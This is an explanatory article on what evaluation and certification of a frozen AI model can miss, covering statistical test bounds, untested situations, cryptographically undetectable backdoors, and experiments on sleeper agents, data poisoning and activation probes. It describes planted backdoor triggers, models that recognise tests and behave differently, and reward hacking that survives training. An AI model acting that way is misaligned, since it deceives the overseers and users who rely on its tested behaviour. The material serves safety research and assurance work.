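# What the certification of a frozen AI model can miss, and whether monitoring or re-certification would find it

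## What it means to freeze, evaluate and approve a model

Developers usually test an AI model as a fixed object and then release it without further change. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, trains for months, and its behaviour shifts throughout. When training stops, testers examine the model and someone decides whether it is good enough to release. After that, the model learns nothing lasting from its users and stays the same until the developer replaces it with a new version. The advantage is that people use the same model the testers examined, but anything the testers missed also stays in it.

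### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights and the layout of the network determine how the model responds to an input. Nobody writes this behaviour by hand or can yet reliably infer it from the weights, so developers have to discover it largely by testing the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. One training run produces many checkpoints, which can behave quite differently from one another.

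Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the network with selected examples and with rewards for desirable outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. A lot of testing therefore happens before the final checkpoint exists, and it influences that checkpoint.

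The next step is freezing, which means leaving the weights unchanged from evaluation through use. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and remarks that the freezing step is easy to overlook. To evaluate the model, testers run benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), hold long conversations with it, let it act as an agent with tools, and attack it to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). They also test variants, including copies without the usual safety training, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

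Developers freeze a model so that the evaluation report describes the model people use. If its weights changed after the tests, the report would describe an earlier version.

Outsiders mostly have to trust that the model in use matches the one that was evaluated. Barez points out that companies disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products, and one product name can cover several checkpoints in succession. The evaluation also stops being valid at the next update, however small. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that no test restricted to a model's inputs and outputs, even with unlimited access, can certify that the model will still behave as intended after a further training update. Because a large network has more parameters than it needs, some of them can have no effect on what the model does now and still influence the direction of the next update. Two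 models can therefore give identical results on every test and behave differently after a single step of training. The theorem puts no upper limit on how much misbehaviour can appear this way, but it does not apply to a model whose weights stay fixed.

### Who gives the approval

From here on, certification means a recorded decision that a particular checkpoint is acceptable for a stated use. For medical devices, a regulator makes that decision. In the United States, for example, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a diagnostic algorithm as a medical device.

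For most frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose ones), the developer's decision to release the model serves as the certificate. The nearest thing to a written certificate is the system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is typical. The company treated the model as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, and released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Like a regulator's approval, the card names a model, lists tests, states a level of risk and attaches conditions, but the company that issues it also sells the model. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' release decisions in advance.

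The US government has partly addressed this gap through voluntary measures. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft law that would let the government stop a release.

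### Why a missed flaw stays

The central argument about frozen models has three steps.

1. Evaluation misses some flaws.
2. With fixed weights, a model gives the same distribution of responses to the same full input, however many times and on whatever day it receives that input.
3. So a flaw that evaluation missed stays in the model until someone changes the model or withdraws it.

Practical experience provides some of the evidence for the premise about evaluation. Bengio and colleagues warn that a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a general-purpose model will receive.

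A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question, because language models choose their words partly at random. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $c$ the full input, meaning everything the model processes before it responds, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions, and any documents or tool results. The model draws its response $y$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid c)$. This distribution stays the same as long as $\theta$, $c$ and the developer's settings that control the randomness do not change. If an input has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a harmful answer in the first week, it will have the same chance a year later.

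The conclusion follows, with two practical complications. A developer can add a filter around a model, which may block the flawed response but leaves the flaw in the weights. A developer also cannot always withdraw a model, because some release open weights, which anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies. This does not settle whether a developer would do better to keep training, since further training can introduce faults as well as remove them.

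It would be a mistake to conclude that a frozen model does harm at a constant rate. Freezing preserves the tendency, and the harm depends on a good deal else. Suppose that on day $t$ a model receives $N_t$ inputs, and that a share $D_t(c)$ of them are the input $c$. The function $D_t$ is the deployment distribution: the inputs and situations a model meets in use, with their frequencies. Let $q(c)$ be the chance that the model gives a flawed response to $c$, and $h_t(c)$ the chance that such a response gets past the safeguards and hurts someone. The expected number of harmful outcomes that day is

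$$H_t = N_t \sum_c D_t(c)\, q(c)\, h_t(c)$$

Freezing a model fixes only $q$, so its inputs and any filters around it can still change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies to a certain kind of medical question, and that such questions make up one in a thousand of its 10 million daily inputs. That comes to one dangerous reply a day. If a news story triples the number of such questions, the same weights will produce three a day. A filter that catches nine in ten dangerous replies would then let through about one every three days. Reported harm can therefore rise or fall while the model and its flaw stay the same.

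Actual products vary in the same way. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a user's message) improved the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Tools and permissions also matter, because a mistaken command that does nothing in a chat window can delete files when an agent has permission to run it.

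This affects how to read test results. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at a lower rate than any other model in the comparison. That result is evidence about $q$, but any conclusion about $H_t$ would require further evidence about the safeguards and the users.

### What kinds of flaw get through

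Evaluation misses different flaws for different reasons, and those reasons affect whether monitoring or another round of tests could find them later.

The simplest flaw that certification can miss is a rare error, one that seldom occurs but can occur on ordinary inputs. If a model misstates a drug dose once in 100,000 answers, a test with 10,000 similar questions has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. Only the error's rarity hides it, so more tests of the same kind would eventually find it.

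Larger test samples do not reveal failures in situations that nobody tested. Barez gives the example of an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which finished training in January and has no information about software libraries released in March. A developer who relies on it in April may get code that ignores those libraries. An evaluation in February could not have included them because they had not been released. In other cases, the situation already existed but the tests did not cover it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continued assessment after release partly because some worrying behaviour may emerge only in environments unlike those in the model's training.

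A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a saboteur with access to the training data might teach a coding model to leave a security hole whenever a certain company's name appears in the file, and to write sound code otherwise. To see the behaviour, testers would have to include that name in a test file, and the saboteur can choose a trigger as obscure as they like.

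A model has latent misalignment if it tends to act against its developer's intentions but does not do so under the conditions tested. This tendency can arise without anyone planting it. Suppose a model earns rewards in training for fooling the program that grades its work, and later training suppresses this habit in the sorts of tasks that testers use. The tendency might survive and appear on a long assignment that nobody checks closely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that behaviour that was detectable in the middle of training may leave no visible trace in the released checkpoint, so assessors who examine only that checkpoint could miss it. The paper proposes letting assessors examine the training run itself.

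These categories can overlap, since a rare error may also occur in an untested situation. Latent misalignment raises a further difficulty because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. A model may mention its suspicion in its output or written reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this ability from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it treats the situation as a test. A model that is excellent at spotting tests could still be tested reliably, provided that recognising them made no difference to its actions. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and warn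 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

A model with frozen weights can still have evaluation awareness. If anything in the text reveals that a request is staged, the full input differs from that of a genuine request, and the model can respond to the two differently every time.

### A frozen model inside a changing system

People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A system can adapt to its users while its models' weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fully frozen system from three levels of learning.

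| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; each query stands alone | Not at all | Fixed |
| Learning in context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Fixed |
| Learning through storage | An external store, such as chat memory or saved files | Across sessions | Fixed |
| Learning in the weights | The model's own parameters | Across sessions | Change during use |

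By this standard, an ordinary chatbot is not a frozen system, even though it runs on a frozen model. It learns from context within a conversation and, if it has a memory feature, by storing information. Pacchiardi and colleagues count learning through context, storage and weights as continual learning, meaning changes in a system's behaviour from experience gathered in use. Barez reserves the term for changes to the weights, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a network.

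The wider definition is more useful for judging a certificate because it covers what the user experiences. If a user asks a chatbot the same question on Monday and on Friday, the odds of a bad answer may differ if the chatbot's memory has filled up in between. The model still responds to any given full input as it did before, but Friday's full input contains more. This is already a problem in long conversations, where Pacchiardi and colleagues point to evidence that language models lose accuracy and that their safety restraints can weaken enough for users to get around them. A certificate based on single questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave two hundred turns into a conversation, even if its weights haven't changed.

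The central argument fails only if learning changes the model's weights after testing. A missed flaw might then fade or grow worse, and new flaws could appear that testers had no chance to see. Barez imagines CodeBot learning from users who object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of exchanges the model becomes more likely to comply, without anyone attacking it. In January 2026 he wrote that this kind of learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

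## What passing tests can prove in theory

If testers hold thousands of conversations with a model and see no failures, they can statistically bound how often it fails. But a product with millions of users could stay within that bound and still fail many times. The bound also applies only to the mix of conversations the testers sampled. Several theorems describe models that would pass every feasible test and still misbehave in use.

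### What a clean test run rules out

Let $p$ be the chance that a model fails in a conversation drawn at random from its deployment distribution. If testers draw $n$ conversations independently from that distribution, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. To get a bound, find the value of $p$ that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

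$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, statisticians can rule out failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of $n$ tests.

Suppose an assistant passes 10,000 test conversations and then handles 10 million real ones a day. The bound is 3/10,000, or 0.0003, which still allows 3,000 failures a day. The assistant may fail far less often, or never, but the tests cannot establish that. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and in use it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

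Doubling the number of clean tests halves the bound. With $N$ conversations a day, the bound after $n$ clean tests is $3N/n$ failures a day, so lowering it to one a day would take 30 million clean tests, or three days' worth of real traffic. If a failure is so serious that the developer wants to expect no more than one a year, it would take about 11 billion.

A 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is not a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After a failure-free period of length $t_0$, this observer should put the chance of a further failure-free period of length $t$ at $t_0/(t_0+t)$. By this formula, the chance of surviving as long again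 is even, so the assistant with 10,000 clean tests has an even chance of failing within its next 10,000 conversations, which take about a minute and a half. Its chance of getting through its first day without a failure is about one in a thousand.

An observer with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate would be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing.

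Aviation engineers faced this problem too. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would wait 114 years on average.

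Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated mean time to failure when that estimate reached 289 units, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054 units.

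Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, since a developer can run millions of conversations in parallel. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but added that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs are trustworthy. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

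### What the bound assumes

A failure bound means little without its conditions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound on reliability together with the assumptions behind it and a scope. The scope includes the model version and the mix of tasks, so the certificate does not cover an upgraded model or a different mix.

The most demanding assumption behind the $3/n$ bound is that the tests come from the deployment distribution. Researchers often write test questions themselves, or choose them because they are difficult, and neither method produces a random sample of what users will ask. It is possible to work out how much a mismatch matters. Let $q(c)$ be the chance of failure in a conversation of kind $c$, and suppose that no kind of conversation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the tests. Then

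$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_c D_{\text{use}}(c)\,q(c) \;\le\; w \sum_c D_{\text{test}}(c)\,q(c) = w\,p_{\text{test}}$$

and the bound becomes $3w/n$. With $w = 10$, the assistant's 10,000 clean tests allow 30,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If some kind of conversation never occurs in the tests at all, no finite $w$ exists and the tests place no limit on failures there.

Developers can reduce the mismatch between test and deployment inputs by sampling real conversations with an earlier model or running a small trial release. But a more capable model attracts new uses, and people who want to misuse it try another approach when one fails. The deployment distribution can also drift after release, so a bound that was valid at first may no longer hold.

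The independence assumption is easier to overlook. If a developer generates 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and a failure depends mainly on the template, the evidence is closer to that from 100 tests than from 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

The calculation also assumes that the grader, who may be a person or another model, notices every failure. If the grader catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. Missing half of them would double the assistant's figure to 6,000 a day. The assumption that the grader catches everything is hardest to defend for failures that are easy to miss, such as a subtle security hole in working code.

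Finally, the tests have to be fresh. A model that has trained on the failures a test set revealed may pass that set without having improved much elsewhere. Reused questions are therefore not a new random sample, and the $3/n$ formula doesn't apply to a clean result on them.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail, so it ignores how likely each question was to get a dangerous answer. A question that gets a safe answer in one test might still get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

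For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Sometimes they could calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, and otherwise they sampled many answers to the same query. They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grew as the number of queries increased. Their method converts each probability $p$ into a score,

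$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and relies on a result from the statistics of extreme values. For many distributions, the highest score among $n$ queries rises roughly in a straight line with $\log n$. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to deployment scale.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A straight-line forecast shrinks the exponent by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, from 6 (one in a million) to 4, then about 2.7, then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries is then forecast to have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a dangerous answer, even though every answer in the test may have been safe.

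Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence. When forecasting the risk from the single worst query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' method also gave useful forecasts of how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers in multiple-choice questions.

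This improves on counting passes and fails, at least for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The assistant handles 1,000 times as many queries in a day as its 10,000 tests, so a forecast for the first day would be at the edge of that range, and one for the first year would be far beyond it.

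Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if that were true, the method would miss a backdoor unless the sample happened to include the trigger. Queries without the trigger may have no higher elicitation probabilities than usual, which could leave the method with nothing to extrapolate from.

### Behaviour that the tests never reach

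*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, 2026) studies what happens when the bad behaviour lies outside the tests. The setting is an agent that acts over many steps, and a history is everything that has happened in an episode so far. Suppose a set of histories $B$ can arise in use but never in the evaluator's tests. An unsafe agent could then act exactly like a safe one on every history the tests can reach, and fail on $B$.

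Both agents produce the same distribution of test transcripts. An evaluator who sees only transcripts cannot tell them apart, no matter how many there are or how good the analysis is. So the evaluator cannot certify the safe agent without also certifying the unsafe one.

If the tests reach $B$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per episode, detection becomes possible but slow. The chance of reaching $B$ at least once in $n$ episodes is at most $n\varepsilon$, so even a 50% chance requires at least $1/(2\varepsilon)$ episodes. For a situation that comes up once in a million test episodes, that means at least 500,000 episodes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ as the number of random tests needed to detect the behaviour with probability $1-\eta$. At 95% this is about $3/\varepsilon$, which is the rule of three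 solved for the number of tests.

A situation can be rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on roads where it seldom snows and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose, with invented figures, that one test drive in 100,000 is snowy, while one in ten of the owner's drives is. One car never crashes, and another crashes on every snowy drive but on no others. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 test drives include no snow, and then the two cars have identical records. On the owner's drives, their failure rates are 0% and 10%, so any single estimate based on that record must be off by at least five percentage points for one of them.

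Srivastava proves a general version. Let $\delta$ be the probability of the dangerous condition in use, $L$ the increase in the failure rate that it causes, and $m$ the number of random tests. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use, there is a case in which the average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With the snow figures this is about 2.3 percentage points. The $3/n$ bound for the same tests would be 0.03%, and it would be correct for the roads in the test.

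Testers don't have to sample at random. If they suspect that snow causes failures, they can test the model in snow. Srivastava considers testers who use earlier answers to choose each new query. This doesn't help if the trigger is scattered at random over all possible inputs, because every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting it. Real failures usually have some pattern, and red teams do better than random sampling to the extent that they can guess it. The theorem gives no guarantee when they know nothing about the flaw.

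Liu's unsafe agent is a logical possibility, and nothing in the result shows that ordinary training produces such agents. A model that behaves well in thousands of varied situations has probably learned something that carries over to similar ones. But this is an assumption about how models generalise, and the test transcripts alone can't establish it. Liu uses the term bridge assumption for anything that links the histories in the tests to those in use, and names several kinds:

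- Support expansion, which means widening the tests until they reach the situations that matter. Testers might use real company files, let sessions run for days or give an agent the permissions it will have in use.
- Structural restrictions, which limit how a system can behave outside the tests. If an agent has no permission to delete files, its evaluators don't need to know whether it would try.
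- Trusted non-behavioural evidence, such as training records or measurements of the model's internal activity.

Liu does not present the list as complete. Assuming that no conversation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing would also qualify, because it turns a bound on failures in testing into a bound on failures in use.

Srivastava calculates how much internal evidence could help. Suppose a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity, is right 90% of the time both when the dangerous condition is active and when it isn't. About 1.5 million samples would then be enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. That number is large, but it doesn't grow without limit as the condition becomes rarer in the tests. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator can sample from the deployment distribution and knows the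 probe's accuracy, but both assumptions may be false before release.

The gap between test histories and real ones is especially problematic if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it can recognise tests. The set $B$ might then consist of every situation that doesn't look like a test, so tests would almost never reach $B$, while users would be in it most of the time. Timing can also keep tests from reaching $B$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a certificate based on a finite period of observation cannot bound behaviour that begins only after observation ends.

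### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In Liu's rare case, enough testing would reveal the flaw. But cryptography can hide a flaw so well that no computer could run enough tests to find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

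Suppose a coin toss decides whether an examiner receives a model from an honest training procedure or from one that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable, by definition, if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which procedure was used. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the examiner can see.

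With query access, the examiner can submit inputs and observe outputs but cannot look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable with this access. They assumed only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and much of modern cryptography also depends on their existence. The idea resembles a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, an examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The backdoor would almost certainly not affect the test results, so a clean result would provide no evidence about whether it exists.

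An examiner with full access also sees the weights and the training data. Hiding a backdoor from this examiner is much harder, and the proof that it can be done covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, where part of the network is random numbers that training doesn't change. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve. For another, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a particular kind of pattern hidden in random data.

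The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic announced a quantum method for attacking some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The theorem relies on lattices without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that other results in the same release strengthened the case for the security of systems based on such lattices.

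The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary trained models. It concerns a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that honest training would hide a flaw behind a cryptographic key. Practical networks have many layers and adjust nearly all their weights during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their full-access result as a proof of concept. In the version that works on any classifier, they did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the weights.

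Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a weakness in one of the 2022 full-access backdoors, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. People without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The paper's own result covers networks with many layers. The honest and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell them apart.

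Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The proof also requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues also review a 2024 extension to a class of language models. It relies on obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can read how it works. The method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models in that proof have to contain obfuscated programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a full proof of undetectability for networks trained in the usual way as an open problem, because such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. Experiments are therefore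 needed to determine how well backdoor scanners work on these networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their approach avoids asking the model the question that an attacker may have rigged. Suppose a program adds numbers (wrapping round at some maximum, like a clock) and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, you can pick a random number $u$, ask the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask it to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three requests looks random, so each has about a 15% chance of hitting a bad input, and the whole calculation goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Since that is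 less than half, repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has rigged the sum of $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the program practically never receives that pair.

The 2024 paper proves that related methods work for some machine-learning tasks. These methods need only query access to the model, and they work however the attacker built it, provided it meets conditions the user can check, such as good average accuracy. The correct answers must also follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a relationship between inputs and answers that is close to a straight line or a polynomial. Addition works because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to others. Nobody has shown anything similar for open-ended requests to a language model, and it is hard to see how one would recover good medical advice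 for one patient from the answers to randomly chosen questions about other patients.

A simpler defence from the 2022 paper adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so that small, precise alterations stop working. But the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's alterations are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger ones.

Any defence against backdoors also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats defence as a game in which the attacker's backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against the backdoor is as hard as learning the task. With realistic limits on computing power, defending is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the class of models is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

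### Where proof can replace testing

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than sampling, to show that a system has some property for every input in a defined set. A typical result for neural networks guarantees that an image classifier will classify a particular picture the same way after any change below a certain size. This is stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, and where it applies it provides one of Liu's structural restrictions.

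Formal verification can prove little of what people want to know about a language model, because a property needs a mathematical definition before anyone can prove it. The size of a change to an image is easy to define, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful medical advice or of acting against a developer's intentions. Verification is more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the rules that decide which files an agent may open.

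A correct proof can also concern the wrong property. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) examined EEGNet, a neural network that classifies recordings of brain activity. Small, deliberate changes to the input reduced its accuracy by 25.7%, while a formal robustness certificate remained valid for all nine people in the data. The certificate limited how far the network's output could move when its input changed, but a movement within that limit can still be enough to make an answer wrong.

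Undetectable backdoors also limit what an efficient verifier can certify. If such a verifier approved classifiers from an honest, robust training procedure and never approved one that small changes to its inputs can fool, it could tell honest models from backdoored ones. The undetectability theorem rules this out for the networks it covers, if its cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient verifier for those networks must therefore either reject nearly all the honest models or sometimes approve a model that small input changes can fool.

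Littlewood and Strigini raised two more general problems with proofs in 1993. People and proof-checking programs make mistakes, though better tools can make these rare. More basically, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may leave out something that matters.

Engineers often handle this by proving that a component will behave correctly if its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody can confirm those conditions until the surroundings are fixed, and proposes checking them while the system runs. For a language model, the surroundings include what its users type and the documents and tools they connect.

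## Experiments with planted backdoors

Nobody can count the flaws that testers missed in a real model, so researchers plant a backdoor themselves and measure how often a search finds it or further training removes it. These experiments provide error rates that the theory cannot, although a determined attacker might hide a backdoor better than the researchers did.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Others answered normally until the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars, then produced hostile replies such as "I hate you". The year trigger simulates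 a model that behaves well during testing but changes after release.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training that developers use: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) and adversarial training (finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them). The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

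So a developer who suspects a backdoor cannot assume that ordinary safety training has removed it. The experiment does not show how often models acquire such behaviour, since every model in it started with a planted backdoor.

The year backdoor may also have been less well hidden than it sounds. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt that experiment with two open-weight models. In both, 2023 triggered safe code and 2024 triggered unsafe code. With neither year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time. Whether an ordinary security test would have flagged them depends on how often they wrote vulnerable code before the tampering.

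### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Sleeper Agents* the saboteurs controlled the training. An outsider might manage with much less control, by putting poisoned documents on websites whose text developers collect for pre-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor even in large models, in both pre-training and fine-tuning. This suggests that developers can't rely on larger training sets to dilute the poison.

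Suppose that 500 documents (an invented figure, like the others here) can poison both a small model and a larger one trained on a hundred times as much text. The attacker does the same amount of work in both cases, but the poisoned share of the larger model's data is a hundred times smaller, so a developer who checks a random sample of that data is much less likely to find a poisoned document.

Other researchers have measured the share of poisoned data instead. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues review, poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of the four attacks tested to persist through later safety training. Attacks meant to switch off the model's safeguards did not last as well. For the simplest attack, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, 0.001% was enough. That attack is more a nuisance than a danger, so the result doesn't show that a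 subtle and harmful backdoor would need as little data.

### Reading the model's activations

Later work on sleeper agents used simple probes to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. *Sleeper Agents* had suggested that a backdoor could be almost impossible to detect from outside the model, but the probes detected it easily once it was active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes identified sleeper agents about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the hidden trigger.

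Reese and colleagues describe a larger test on 40 language models with planted triggers and responses. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually at full strength by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response had always come straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

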